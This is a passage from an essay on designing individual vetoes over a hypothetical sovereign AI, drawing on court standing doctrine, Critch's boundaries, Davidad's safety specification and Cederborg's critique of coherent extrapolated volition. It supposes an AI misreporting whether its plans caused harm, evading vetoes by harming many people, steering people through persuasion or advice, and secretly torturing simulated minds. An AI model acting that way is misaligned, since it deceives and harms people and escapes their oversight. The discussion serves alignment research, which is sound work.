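The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which people should have a say in a decision if it binds them, as a law binds citizens. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. The all-subjected principle may not be much narrower than its rival, even though French laws affect many people they don't seem to bind. Arrhenius notes that South African law arguably binds everyone on Earth, because anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted. Goodin adds that many states also claim the power to prosecute foreigners abroad, for example for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism.

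Under a single global ruler, the principle excludes nobody even on its ordinary reading, because it distinguishes people by whose laws they live under, and everyone would live under the AI's. Applying it to each action separately, so that only people whom the AI orders or forces to do something have a claim, would shorten the list but pick the wrong people. The farmers would have no veto over the cooling plan, because it doesn't order them to do anything, while a burglar could veto being locked out. Valentini similarly argues that you may keep a stranger out of your flat without first giving him a say in the decision.

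### What courts require

When somebody brings a complaint, a court has to decide whether that person is affected in the way needed to bring it. If so, the person has standing, which gives them a say in the form of a hearing, but not a veto. If the measure is lawful, the claimant loses, however many others make the same argument. Courts could therefore be much more generous with standing than the designers of an AI could be with vetoes, though some courts are very strict.

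One of the strictest tests comes from the Court of Justice's *Plaumann & Co. v Commission of the European Economic Community* (1963). Plaumann, a Hamburg clementine importer, asked the court to annul the Commission's refusal to let West Germany partly suspend its customs duties on fresh mandarins and clementines from outside the Community. Because the Commission had addressed its decision to the German government, Plaumann had to show that the decision was of "direct and individual concern" to the company. The court held that this required something that set Plaumann apart from everyone else, much as being the addressee would. Plaumann failed because anyone can start importing clementines at any time.

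This would work well as a veto rule for the medical treatment, because the treatment singles out the patient. But anyone can open a bakery or take up farming, so the baker and the farmers would have no veto, however much they lost.

The same court applied the test to climate change in *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021). The claimants were an association of young Sami and 36 people from families in five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji who worked in farming or tourism. They wanted the EU to cut its emissions to at least 50% to 60% below 1990 levels by 2030, instead of the planned 40%. To show individual concern, they argued that climate change hurt each of them in a different way, through drought, floods, melting snow or heatwaves. A lower court had agreed that climate change is likely to affect everyone in some way, but held that being affected differently from other people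 is not enough, because otherwise everyone would have standing. The Court of Justice upheld that decision.

The claimants also argued that the EU's measures infringed their fundamental rights. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Armando Ferrão Carvalho and Others v. The European Parliament and the Council*, the court replied that such general measures are always likely to concern somebody's fundamental rights, so this argument would let anyone sue. Nozick's boundaries have a similar problem if dust counts as crossing them.

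Critics call this result the Plaumann paradox. The more serious and widespread the damage, the less protection each affected person gets. Labus (2026), in *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation*, reports the complaint of a lawyer for the Carvalho families that the test requires exclusive concern, not individual concern. She also describes an alternative that Advocate General Jacobs, one of the court's advisers, proposed in the early 2000s. He would have given standing to anyone whose interests a measure substantially harms or is liable to harm. The court rejected his test. More recently, it did not follow another adviser who asked for a more flexible approach in a case about flavoured heated tobacco.

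Jacobs's test seems better for deciding who gets a hearing than who gets a veto. If a hundred million farmers make the same complaint, one judgment can answer them all, but a veto rule based on the test would give each of them a veto.

### Associations, American courts and states

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not part of the EU, took a different approach in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four women and an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. Labus notes that this court, too, accepted that climate change may directly affect everyone to some degree. It therefore required individuals to show that they faced especially intense effects and had a pressing need for protection, which the four women failed to do. But it heard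 the association's complaint on behalf of people at risk, and ruled that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), the court again rejected the individuals' complaints and heard the associations', but ruled for the government.

An association could also hold a veto. If a union represented ten million farmers, the AI could bargain with one objector instead of ten million. But if the union accepted a payment that one farmer would refuse, she could no longer decide for herself. The self-regarding veto is supposed to protect individuals from groups as well as from the AI, and a union veto would protect the group at her expense.

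In the United States, claimants need an injury of their own. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group challenged a rule that let federal agencies support projects abroad without consulting wildlife officials about endangered species. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where they said such projects threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and they hoped to go back. The Supreme Court held that claimants must show a concrete and particular injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused, and that a ruling in their favour would probably put right. The group lost because the two members had no definite plans to return.

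In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the same court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The judges held, five to four, that the state's loss of its own land to rising seas was injury enough, even though many others shared the risk. They gave extra weight to Massachusetts being a state, so a private landowner might not have succeeded. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, partly because he thought the idea of global warming was hard to reconcile with the requirement of a particular injury.

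An injury can be particular to someone without being unique. If a farmer's field dries up, the injury is her own even if a million other fields dry up too. Requiring a particular injury is a better test for vetoes than Plaumann's, because it excludes people who only disapprove of an action and keeps people who lose something. But the injury need not be large, so the stranger who waits an extra day for a hospital bed might qualify.

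The usual standard between states is significant harm. Each state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't significantly harm the environment of other states. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explained in 2001 that significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The standard doesn't give neighbours a veto. When Spain objected to French plans to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees, arbitrators ruled in 1957 that France had to take Spain's interests into account but did not need its agreement.

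In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice confirmed that this duty covers greenhouse gas emissions. It also found that states owe their duties to protect the climate to all other states. Any state may therefore call a violator to account, though only injured states can claim reparation for themselves. This is the opposite of the Plaumann test, because a harm that reaches everyone is a reason to let every state complain. But only governments can use this right, so a Ugandan farmer would have to persuade hers to complain, and it might not want to if the rest of the country gained from the cooling.

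The table shows who would have a veto if designers borrowed these tests. It assumes that unwanted medical treatment counts as an injury to the patient and that people's losses are large.

| Test | Medical treatment | Cooling plan | Free factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something sets you apart from everyone else (Plaumann) | The patient | Nobody | Nobody |
| Substantial harm to your interests (Jacobs) | The patient, and perhaps her brother | Farmers who lose harvests | Producers who lose their trade |
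| An injury of your own (Lujan) | The patient, and perhaps the stranger waiting for a bed | Farmers who can trace their losses to the plan | Producers who lose their trade |
| Significant environmental harm to a state | Nobody | Governments of badly affected countries | Nobody, unless the factories pollute |

### When more victims mean fewer complaints

If people must show a special injury to get a veto, an AI can avoid vetoes by harming more people. A farmer could object if the AI took the rain from her farm alone, but not if it took the same amount from every farm in the world, although the total loss would be many millions of times greater. A numerical cut-off avoids this problem because anyone whose loss exceeds the limit gets a veto, however many others lose as much.

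Judges who deny standing for widely shared harms have a reasonable defence. Someone the government singles out may have only the courts to turn to, but when a policy hurts most people, they can vote the government out. This argument is weaker when the victims live abroad, as some of the Carvalho families did, and it would not apply to a sovereign AI that never faced an election.

### Who applies the test?

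The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that a rule giving decisions to the people they affect can never be applied, because somebody first has to decide who those people are. If that decision also belongs to the people it affects, somebody has to identify them too, and so on. Arrhenius answers that we should identify the affected people using a theory of which effects matter and evidence about what a decision will do, instead of holding another vote. He compares this to utilitarianism, since no utilitarian has suggested that the principle of maximising well-being should also determine what well-being is. That seems right, but somebody still has to weigh the evidence, and if the ruler is a superintelligence, it may be the only one able to do so.

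Suppose a farmer's rains fail two years after the AI releases its particles. There were droughts before the plan too, and only the AI has a model good enough to tell whether the plan caused this one. If the AI reports that it did not, she cannot veto the next release or show that the report is wrong. She still has a right to veto anything that affects her, but the AI decides when that right applies.

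Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. Rost's example is central banks, which publish their reasoning, answer legislators' questions and can have their leaders replaced. If a bank's reasoning is obscure, legislators can still see whether it is meeting its inflation target and replace its leaders if it isn't. With a superintelligence, all of these checks would weaken together, because people would struggle to follow its reasoning, question its answers and know when it deserved to be replaced. Rost thinks the AI might even be the only one able to tell whether people were measuring the right things. Rost assumes the AI is trying to do its job, so good intentions would not solve the problem.

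The problem is less severe for some vetoes, because people can sometimes tell that the AI is affecting them without understanding how it works. The man who refuses surgery knows that the body is his, and Ana knows where her garden ends. A small rise in someone's risk of cancer, or a shift in the rain, is much harder to check. Designers who worried about the AI's honesty would therefore have a reason to base the protected domain mainly on effects that people can recognise for themselves, although the farmers would again be among those who lost out.

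Rost gives an example of what can happen when a ruler has the last word on the limits of its own power. National parliaments in the EU can object that a proposed law should be left to member states, and if enough of them do, the European Commission has to review it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to take collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked political support, not because the parliaments were right. Rost cites scholars who found that the parliaments had mostly objected to the law's merits rather than the level at which it would be made. People with vetoes would probably also attack proposals they dislike by disputing who should decide.

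### Outside judges and the benefit of the doubt

Rost suggests that independent judges could enforce the limits on an AI's authority, and that several AIs with different aims could check one another. Human judges might have to rely on the ruling AI for their evidence. Other AIs could examine that evidence properly, but AIs trained in similar ways might all make the same mistake. Still, if the AIs disagreed about whether the plan had caused the drought, people would know to be cautious, even if they couldn't follow the argument.

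Judges could also check the AI's past forecasts. If it had predicted that 2% of farms would lose their rain and 10% did, the judges would trust its next forecast less. Rost doubts that this would be enough, because the AI changes the world it makes predictions about and could anticipate how people would assess it. Judges would also have no closely comparable forecasts to check for an action that nobody has tried, such as cooling the planet.

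When judges can't tell who is right, they need a rule for which side wins. They could favour the objector, so that anyone who claims an effect within their protected domain has a veto unless the AI proves otherwise. The AI would then gain nothing by keeping people ignorant, since it would lose whenever it failed to explain itself.

But judges would make mistakes, and one mistaken veto is enough to stop a plan. Suppose one person in 10,000 wrongly claims that the cooling plan will harm them. That is 800,000 false claims worldwide. If the judges uphold one in 1,000 of these, 800 people who should have no veto can block the plan. To have a 50% chance of upholding none, the judges could wrongly uphold only about one false claim in 1.15 million. Rejecting genuine claims would hardly affect the result. If a hundred million farmers had genuine claims and the judges rejected 99% of them, a million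 farmers could still stop the plan.

The reverse is true when an action is directed at one person. If the AI plans to rewire Dave's brain, hardly anyone else can plausibly claim that the brain is theirs, so a presumption in favour of objectors would let in few false claims. But if the judges wrongly reject Dave's claim, nobody else can stop the AI. It therefore makes sense to give objectors the benefit of the doubt when an action is aimed at particular people, and to demand better evidence when a plan affects millions. This is uncomfortably close to the Plaumann test, because it makes it harder for people to complain about widely shared harm, though here they could succeed with good enough evidence.

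A claim could bring a pause instead of a veto, with the AI waiting for a fixed time while judges heard all the objections together. This would give people a say and a chance to find out what the AI had missed. Waiting a few months to build a railway would do little harm, but people could die if the AI had to wait that long when a flood was coming. The judges would therefore need to allow exceptions for emergencies, but an AI could then avoid the pause by not announcing its plans until they were urgent.

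## Boundaries defined by information flow

Most of the definitions so far need somebody to decide which interests, rights or losses count. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, hoped to find people's boundaries by observing the world, without settling any moral question first. In a series of posts begun in 2022, he described a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, in physical space or in a more abstract space such as a computer network. He wanted to draw boundaries where causal influence is weak, rather than around people's rights as Nozick did. Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, lists Critch's examples, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Some writers call these boundaries membranes.

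Critch treats boundaries as more basic than preferences. Observers have to infer what people want from their behaviour, but two observers with opposed values could in principle find the same boundary by measuring how much information crosses it. It is also possible to leave a bacterium's membrane intact without knowing what the bacterium wants. Critch suspects that living things tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries because boundaries are easy to recognise, though he calls this speculation.

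### Inside, outside and in between

Suppose a prisoner's only contact with the world is a daily letter. If you know his state of mind this morning and have read today's letter, no other news from outside will help you predict his mood this evening. The letter is then a Markov blanket, something that separates two parts of the world so that, once you know its state, learning about one part gives you no more information about the other.

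Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, splits the blanket in two according to the direction of influence, which divides the world into four parts:

- V is the inside, such as a person's thoughts and organs.
- P is the passive boundary, which the outside mostly controls, such as the light that reaches the person's eyes.
- A is the active boundary, which the inside mostly controls, such as speech and movement.
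- O is the outside, meaning everything else.

He defines a living system as a part of the world whose inside and boundary together make decisions that keep this arrangement going. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, admired the post but doubted that boundaries divide so neatly, because both sides seem to control some parts and neither seems to control others. In a handshake, for example, the pressure on your palm depends on both people.

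Critch then measures how much gets past the boundary. If V′ is the state of the inside one moment later, and likewise for the other letters, then at each moment

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; O | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, O′ ; V | A, P, O).

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the average number of bits you learn about X from Y when you already know Z. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Infiltration is influence that reaches someone without passing through the passive boundary. Exfiltration is information that leaves a person other than through their actions, as it would if a machine read their mind. Critch combines the figures for different moments, for example by averaging them or taking the highest. If this defined the protected domain, Ana could veto any action that raised either figure for her.

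Suppose Dave is equally likely to choose tea or coffee if left alone. The AI tosses a fair coin and tries to make him choose tea on heads and coffee on tails.

| What the AI does | What Dave's senses register | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Shows him the word "tea" or "coffee" | The word | 0 bits |
| Stimulates his brain by radio and always gets its way | Nothing | 1 bit |
| Stimulates his brain by radio and gets its way 90% of the time | Nothing | 0.53 bits |
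| Always stimulates his brain towards tea, without tossing a coin | Nothing | 0 bits |

The first row is zero even if Dave always obeys the screen, because anyone who knows what he sees learns nothing more from the coin. More seriously, the last row is zero because mutual information measures how two things vary together, and an AI that is certain to do something does not vary. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (Demski, 2023) makes the related point that in a model containing complete information about the world, everything is trivially independent of everything else, so any set of things counts as a blanket. To detect the AI's influence in the last row, one has to ask what Dave would have drunk if the AI had left him alone, which requires a baseline.

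If the AI scanned Dave's brain and recorded his choice before he revealed it, that would be one bit of exfiltration. If the boundary is drawn at Ana's skin, reading her letters would not count as exfiltration, because she let the information out herself by writing it down.

### Consent as a decision rule

A surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through the patient's boundary, so the theory needs an account of consent. Critch's account uses a decision rule, which takes the present state of someone's inside and boundary and gives probabilities for what they will think and do next. He imagines two single-celled creatures, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open its membrane, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

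This definition gives the right answer about the medical treatment. The patient's own decision lets the surgeon cross her boundary, and nobody crosses her brother's. Operating on the man who refuses surgery would override his decision rule.

But a decision rule only predicts what someone will do, and Critch stresses that it can predict well even if the decisions aren't good. If Dave gives in to anyone who flatters him, an AI can flatter him into an operation without interfering with his rule. A comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) raises the same difficulty about cells. A cell lets in some viruses much as it takes in nutrients. The commenter could not explain why only the virus would violate the cell's boundary without mentioning the cell's preferences, which Critch wanted to do without.

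### Davidad's safety specification

The best-known plan to use such boundaries came from the researcher David Dalrymple (known as Davidad). He explained it in a dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), when he had about £50 million from the British government to spend over three years. Under his Open Agency Architecture, people keep a superintelligence isolated and take from it only plans for limited tasks over a limited time, and only after verifying that each plan meets safety criteria. One criterion is that the plan does not violate humans' natural boundaries.

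Davidad hopes there is a list of features, simple enough for people to understand, such that an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely under a plan that kept them all near zero. He calls this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. He thought boundary violations could supply much of the list without anyone having to write down human values in full. A guide quoted in Lakin's compilation explains that the system would protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary. Davidad agreed that the system would need separate goals for things like clean air and water.

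This is a ban rather than a veto because it applies whether or not the person minds. Davidad pointed out that without what he calls boundary protocols, patients could not stop an overzealous protector from blocking the surgeon's knife. He thought Critch's idea of such protocols would be better than his own version if it worked, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. A veto could serve as a simple protocol, letting the AI cross a boundary unless its owner objects. For surgery, though, most people would want the AI to wait for their consent.

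### Food, bread and dust

When a reader of Lakin's 2024 post asked about several awkward cases, Davidad replied that to pierce a person's boundary is to make a model that treats the person as a separate agent predict less accurately than it otherwise would have, relative to a model that lets influence cross the boundary freely.

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
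| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | The AI needs separate goals to cover this |
| Withholding a cure | Definitely not | Failing to help changes nothing |
| Encasing a house in concrete with the owner inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
| Giving away food that someone would have bought | Probably not | They can refuse it |
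| Showing someone an advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement is of a familiar kind |

The free factories resemble the gift of food, so the baker has no veto. Losing the rain resembles losing a food source, so the farmers have no veto either, which leaves each person's veto with a very narrow domain. Davidad's separate goals might keep the farmers fed, but the AI would then be balancing those goals itself, and a farmer could not refuse the balance it chose.

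In a comment on Lakin's compilation, Leventov described an AI that runs the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then switches everything off. It could let everyone starve without crossing any boundary. Lakin replied that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft. That seems right, but it protects only the people the AI had agreed to support.

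Unlike the loss of rain, the dust from the cooling plan ends up inside people. Evan Miyazono, commenting on the dialogue with Davidad, doubted that there was a single rule for which substances, and how much of them, a person may put into someone else. He wondered about the carbon dioxide in his own breath, a little alcohol, and a lot of alcohol. If any amount counts, the dust gives everyone a veto, as it did under Nozick's theory.

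### How many bits are too many?

If every inward flow counted, sunlight, speech, prices and news would affect Ana, and the unanimity rule would return. Critch avoids some of this by exempting whatever comes in through the senses, but no boundary stops all the other flows. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) gives the examples of viruses that people cannot keep out and brain waves that leak into their surroundings. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) says there are no true Markov blankets around agents, and allows a tolerance of ε bits. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) also treats separation as a matter of degree, giving each point in space a value between 0 and 1. A veto based on either idea would need a cut-off, as a veto based on losses did.

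Bits are a worse unit for a cut-off than money or risk, because they do not measure how much an effect matters. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to release an undetectable gas that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing Dave. If we count only whether he dies, the infiltration is about 0.0005 bits. If the coin instead decides whether a radio pulse makes him hiccup, the infiltration is a full bit, or 2,000 times as much. A limit low enough to forbid the gas would also forbid the hiccup and many other trivial effects.

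*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) contains a similar result about what people can control. Relabelling the outcomes leaves the total mutual information unchanged, even if it reduces the success rate of the paper's method for telling whether people get what they want to zero. If the AI swapped all the switches in Ana's house overnight, each switch would still control exactly one light, so her actions would carry as much information as before, but she would keep turning on the wrong light.

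A very low limit on the number of bits would protect Ana from the AI, but it would also leave her with little influence over what the AI did. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) considers an agent whose actions and observations are connected only through a record of at most b bits. It proves that the influence of the agent's actions on its observations, plus the influence of its observations on its actions, cannot exceed b bits. If b is 10 and what Ana observes already influences her actions by 8 bits, her actions can influence what she observes by at most 2 bits.

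### Persuasion through the front door

Critch's measure would not count it as infiltration if an AI talked Dave into anything, because the words arrive through his ears. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Lakin's 2023 post, found little comfort in knowing that an attacker can reach you only through the expected channel. He added that if a superintelligence does not make its messages safe for people, the only responsible course might be to take in nothing for a very long time.

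Davidad agreed this was a weak point. He would count unprecedented superstimuli as violations, but he thought familiar advertising tricks were already bad enough, and that the theory needed more protection against psychological harm. One of his suggestions was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. AIs of roughly human ability would inspect each proposed action and reject any they could read as a meaningful message.

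That might work for an isolated system, but it doesn't work for a veto. People can't sensibly refuse a plan that nobody has explained to them, and often only the AI could explain it. Human experts might relay a summary, but they would have to understand the plan first.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how someone might lose control to an AI that gives advice. In the model, the person sometimes does what the AI recommends and otherwise acts as usual. If the AI can recommend anything the person could do, including carrying on as before, then more influence never puts it at a disadvantage. According to the paper, this is the realistic case for a language model, which can write almost any message. A well-meaning AI might therefore see no drawback in making people trust it increasingly, and Critch's measure would not register the change.

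### Harm that never reaches Steve

Cederborg's *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024) describes a harm that even a perfect boundary would not prevent. In its example, Steve's boundary is so strict that the AI can't change anything he does or experiences, or learn anything from inside it. But the AI is trying to hurt him, and it can ask Bob, who also wants to hurt Steve and knew him before the AI existed, what kinds of minds Steve would care about. The AI then creates those minds and makes them suffer, without Steve ever finding out.

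Infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, because nothing inside Steve changes and the AI got everything it needed to know from Bob. But most people who found out that someone had secretly tortured their children would think it concerned them just as much as if it had been done openly. This counts against the view that Steve is unharmed and only the new minds have a complaint.

The designers could give the new minds boundaries, so that hurting them would usually count as a violation. This would help, but the AI might create them already in pain and then not need to cross any boundary. A reader of Lakin's post suggested that a person's membrane might include the things they care about. Cederborg answers that extending everybody's membrane like this leads to contradictions, because two people may care deeply about the same historical monument and want different things done with it. It would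 also bring back the brother's veto over his sister's treatment, since he cares about her too. She consents and the suffering minds don't, which is a reason to protect the minds but doesn't provide a test of what affects Steve.

Lakin claims only that intact boundaries would give people a minimum of safety. Cederborg accepts that boundaries could be useful when no clever AI is trying to hurt Steve. But if one is, Cederborg argues, fixing every gap humans can find will not be enough, because the AI will find others. Cederborg therefore wants the protection to cover which goals about Steve the AI adopts.

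Even a benevolent AI might make hundreds of copies of Steve's late mother to test treatments for dementia, and not tell him because it decided that knowing would only upset him. Under this definition he would have no veto, though he might object to this more than to anything the AI could do to his garden.

Another commenter on Lakin's post suspected that every definition of a membrane would fail in one of two ways. Either it would allow some easily described way to torture or destroy people without piercing their membranes, or people's membranes would overlap so much that they pierced one another's all the time, and everything would depend on implied consent. A defender of the idea replied that nobody had shown this for every possible definition. That is fair, but the defender did not offer a definition that avoids both problems.

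### Whose boundary?

To protect Ana's boundary, an AI first has to find it. Demski's post presents an argument from Sam Eisenstat that a Markov blanket can't locate it. A blanket is a fixed set of points in a model of the world, but Ana moves around, and where she goes depends on what she sees, so no fixed set of points will always contain her and nothing else. Building a model with a part labelled "Ana" would require having already found her. John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be a quantity, such as the temperature of her skin, wherever she is. Demski later added a note that the argument had made an unnecessary assumption.

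Newer methods let boundaries move. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, describe an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as inside, outside or boundary, and can change the labels over time. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) objects that the algorithm finds whichever boundary the data support most strongly, with no guidance about what the boundary should mean or do.

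That is a serious limitation for a rule about people. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock also has a fairly clear boundary, which usually lasts longer than a living thing's. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that minds have nested boundaries, some of which include objects outside the body. Ana's diary might then be part of her mind.

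Zarncke tried to find agents in unlabelled data from a simulation of simple machines. The program quickly merged agents that shared resources. It would also treat separate solar panels as one agent if they all responded to the sun in the same way. If an AI assigned vetoes by this method, a couple who shared a house and a bank account might get one between them, and a field of solar panels might get another. Zarncke's method is not ready for real-world data, and a better one might separate the couple, but no measurement of information could show that the couple should have vetoes and the solar panels should not. Lakin's version relies on a moral judgement because it assumes that the boundaries to protect are those of humans and other beings that matter morally.

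### Measuring power instead of flow

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures what people are able to bring about instead of what crosses their boundaries. In the simplest case, a fully rational person makes one choice, and each possible outcome is a goal they might have. Their power is then

log₂ Σ_s (best chance of achieving s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the outcomes s, and a ζ above 1 gives less credit for unreliable results. Suppose a farmer can be certain of a wheat harvest if she plants wheat, and of a barley harvest if she plants barley. Her power is log₂(1 + 1), which is 1. If the cooling plan dries out her fields so that every crop fails, only one outcome is left, and her power falls to log₂ 1, which is 0. Infiltration does not register this loss, because nothing has got past her senses.

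A veto based on losses of power would protect the farmer. It might even protect Steve, if the outcomes that counted included whether those minds suffer, because he could no longer bring about a world in which they don't. But the baker would also get a veto, since she can no longer make a living from bread, and so would anyone who had hoped to marry someone the AI introduced to somebody else. To deny the suitor a veto but give the farmer one, the designers would have to decide which outcomes people are entitled to control, which is the kind of moral question Critch had hoped to avoid.

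## A veto over the AI's goals instead of its actions

Every definition so far limits what the AI may do to people. Cederborg thinks a limit should apply earlier, when the AI takes on its goals. He wants each person to have a say in which preferences about them the AI adopts. The AI could still affect Steve in many ways, but it would not set out to hurt him just because other people wanted it to. The idea began as a fix for a plan that derives an AI's goal from everyone on Earth.

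### A goal taken from everyone

The plan is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital explains it with the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you bring that, because your friend would want it if they knew what was there. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, and act on whatever most of them would agree on. For instance, it would protect people from extermination but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

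One version handles disagreements through an imaginary parliament, in which a delegate bargains for each person's informed wishes. Nick Bostrom had suggested such a parliament for a single person torn between moral theories, and Yudkowsky proposed using it for billions of people. The delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote by letting one random delegate decide everything. Nobody holds the lottery, but the prospect of losing it makes a 51% majority negotiate with the other 49%, whom it could otherwise ignore.

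Cederborg noticed that this arrangement gives the most power to whoever wants to do the most harm. Yudkowsky agreed in a note that he added to Arbital's page in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, an empty one 0 and hell −100, then the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

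to everyone else. They would do slightly better by giving the fanatics the entire future in exchange for staying out of hell. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason to drop the lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out his plan.

Smaller groups need a worse threat. If fanatics make up a share f of the population, they can demand everything once hell is more than (1 − f)/f times as bad as a good future is good. For 1% of people, the threshold is 99 times, and for one person in a million it is about a million times. A reader objected that an outcome can only be so bad for someone. If hell can be at most 100 times as bad as a good future is good, one fanatic in a million could extract only about 0.01% of the future's value. Cederborg replied that a superintelligence could always think of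 something far worse than its victims could imagine, which would let a handful of fanatics control the result. In Yudkowsky's example, 1% of people would be enough even if Cederborg is wrong.

### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg's repair is a rule about which preferences the delegates may bring to the parliament. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI's counting it. The same goes for everyone else. In symbols, let R(p) be the set of people whom preference p is about. The AI counts p if and only if, for every person i in R(p),

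p expresses concern for i's well-being, or i would approve of counting p.

Fanatics may still want Steve in hell, but their delegates can't ask for it, so they can no longer use it as a threat. The rule is one way to meet the more general requirement that people have meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to them.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* uses Dave's knuckle-cracking to show that no AI can meet this requirement and also do what a group wants, since the group wants Dave changed and he doesn't. Accepting the requirement means giving up extrapolated volition as well as the lottery. Cederborg thinks this seems strange only if we imagine that a group has a will that is bound to be good for its members. Doing what a group wants could be as bad for its members as doing what a person wants could be for that person's cells. If Gregg wants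 to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living body behind, for example, doing what he wants will kill every one of his cells.

### From limits on actions to limits on goals

*A necessary Membrane formalism feature* argues for the requirement in a particular setting. A sovereign AI takes its goal from billions of people, treats them all by the same rules and gives them all the same kind of protection. The argument runs roughly as follows:

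1. A clever AI that wants to hurt Steve can find ways of doing so that no human would think of.
2. The designers can close only the gaps that they can find.
3. If any gap remains, the AI can hurt Steve while sincerely respecting every limit on its actions.
4. So Steve is reliably safe only if the AI doesn't want to hurt him.
5. Whether it wants to depends on which preferences about him it adopts.
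6. If his protection doesn't cover that choice, it can't stop the AI from adopting a preference for hurting him.
7. So his protection must cover that choice.

Step 2 seems right for any limit that leaves the AI free to be useful. The designers could avoid listing every method by forbidding the AI to do anything that makes a difference to Steve without his permission, but a ban that wide would stop the AI from doing almost anything. A narrower ban would miss some harms, such as the secret torture of minds that Steve would care about.

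The last step is weaker, because the argument shows that something must keep hostile preferences out of the AI's goal, but not that Steve himself must do so. The designers could exclude them on his behalf. A reader similarly proposed that the AI ignore any preference for making another person worse off. Cederborg answered that people have too many other reasons for wanting terrible things. George might just think it would be nice if all heretics received some particular treatment, without caring whether they suffered. A ban on malice could miss this preference, but Steve would notice it at once. That is a good practical reason to ask Steve, though it does not prove that nothing else could work.

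### Two temples and one heap of stones

Vetoes over outcomes conflict when people care about the same thing, as in Cederborg's example of the historical monument. In a later, more detailed version, builders in ancient Egypt took the stones of a Middle Kingdom temple to build a New Kingdom one, which was also destroyed. Intef believes the AI has a duty to rebuild the older temple from the original stones, while Ahmose believes it has a duty to rebuild the newer one.

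Neither man wants to harm anyone, but the AI can't give both of them control over the stones. If each has only a veto, the stones stay where they are, and both men think the AI has failed in its duty.

Vetoes over goals don't clash like this. Intef's preference is about a temple, so Ahmose can't strike it out, and Intef can't strike out Ahmose's. The AI weighs the two, and one man may be bitterly disappointed. If Intef also wants the AI to whip Ahmose for his errors, Ahmose can strike out that preference, and the AI still has many others to act on. Enough vetoes over actions would leave the AI with nothing it could do, but a veto over a preference removes only one of its reasons for acting.

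For the same reason, a veto over goals protects people less. The AI may still do something Steve hates, as long as its reasons have nothing to do with him. Cederborg accepts that Steve might end up wishing nobody had built the AI.

### Allowing only what leaves everyone better off

Davidad looked for a way to protect individuals through the outcomes themselves. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, he wrote that we have a duty to propose plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", so that people gain and nobody loses. To find such a plan, he suggested a standard method from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the plan x with the largest product of gains,

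(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ),

where uᵢ(x) is how good the plan is for person i and dᵢ is what that person could expect from a random dictator. If even one person gains nothing, the whole product is zero.

Cederborg objected that the random dictator would again hand power to the fanatics. Davidad replied that he meant a dictator who could choose only among plans that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligence. Under that limit, no dictator could choose to hurt heretics, because doing so would make the heretics worse off.

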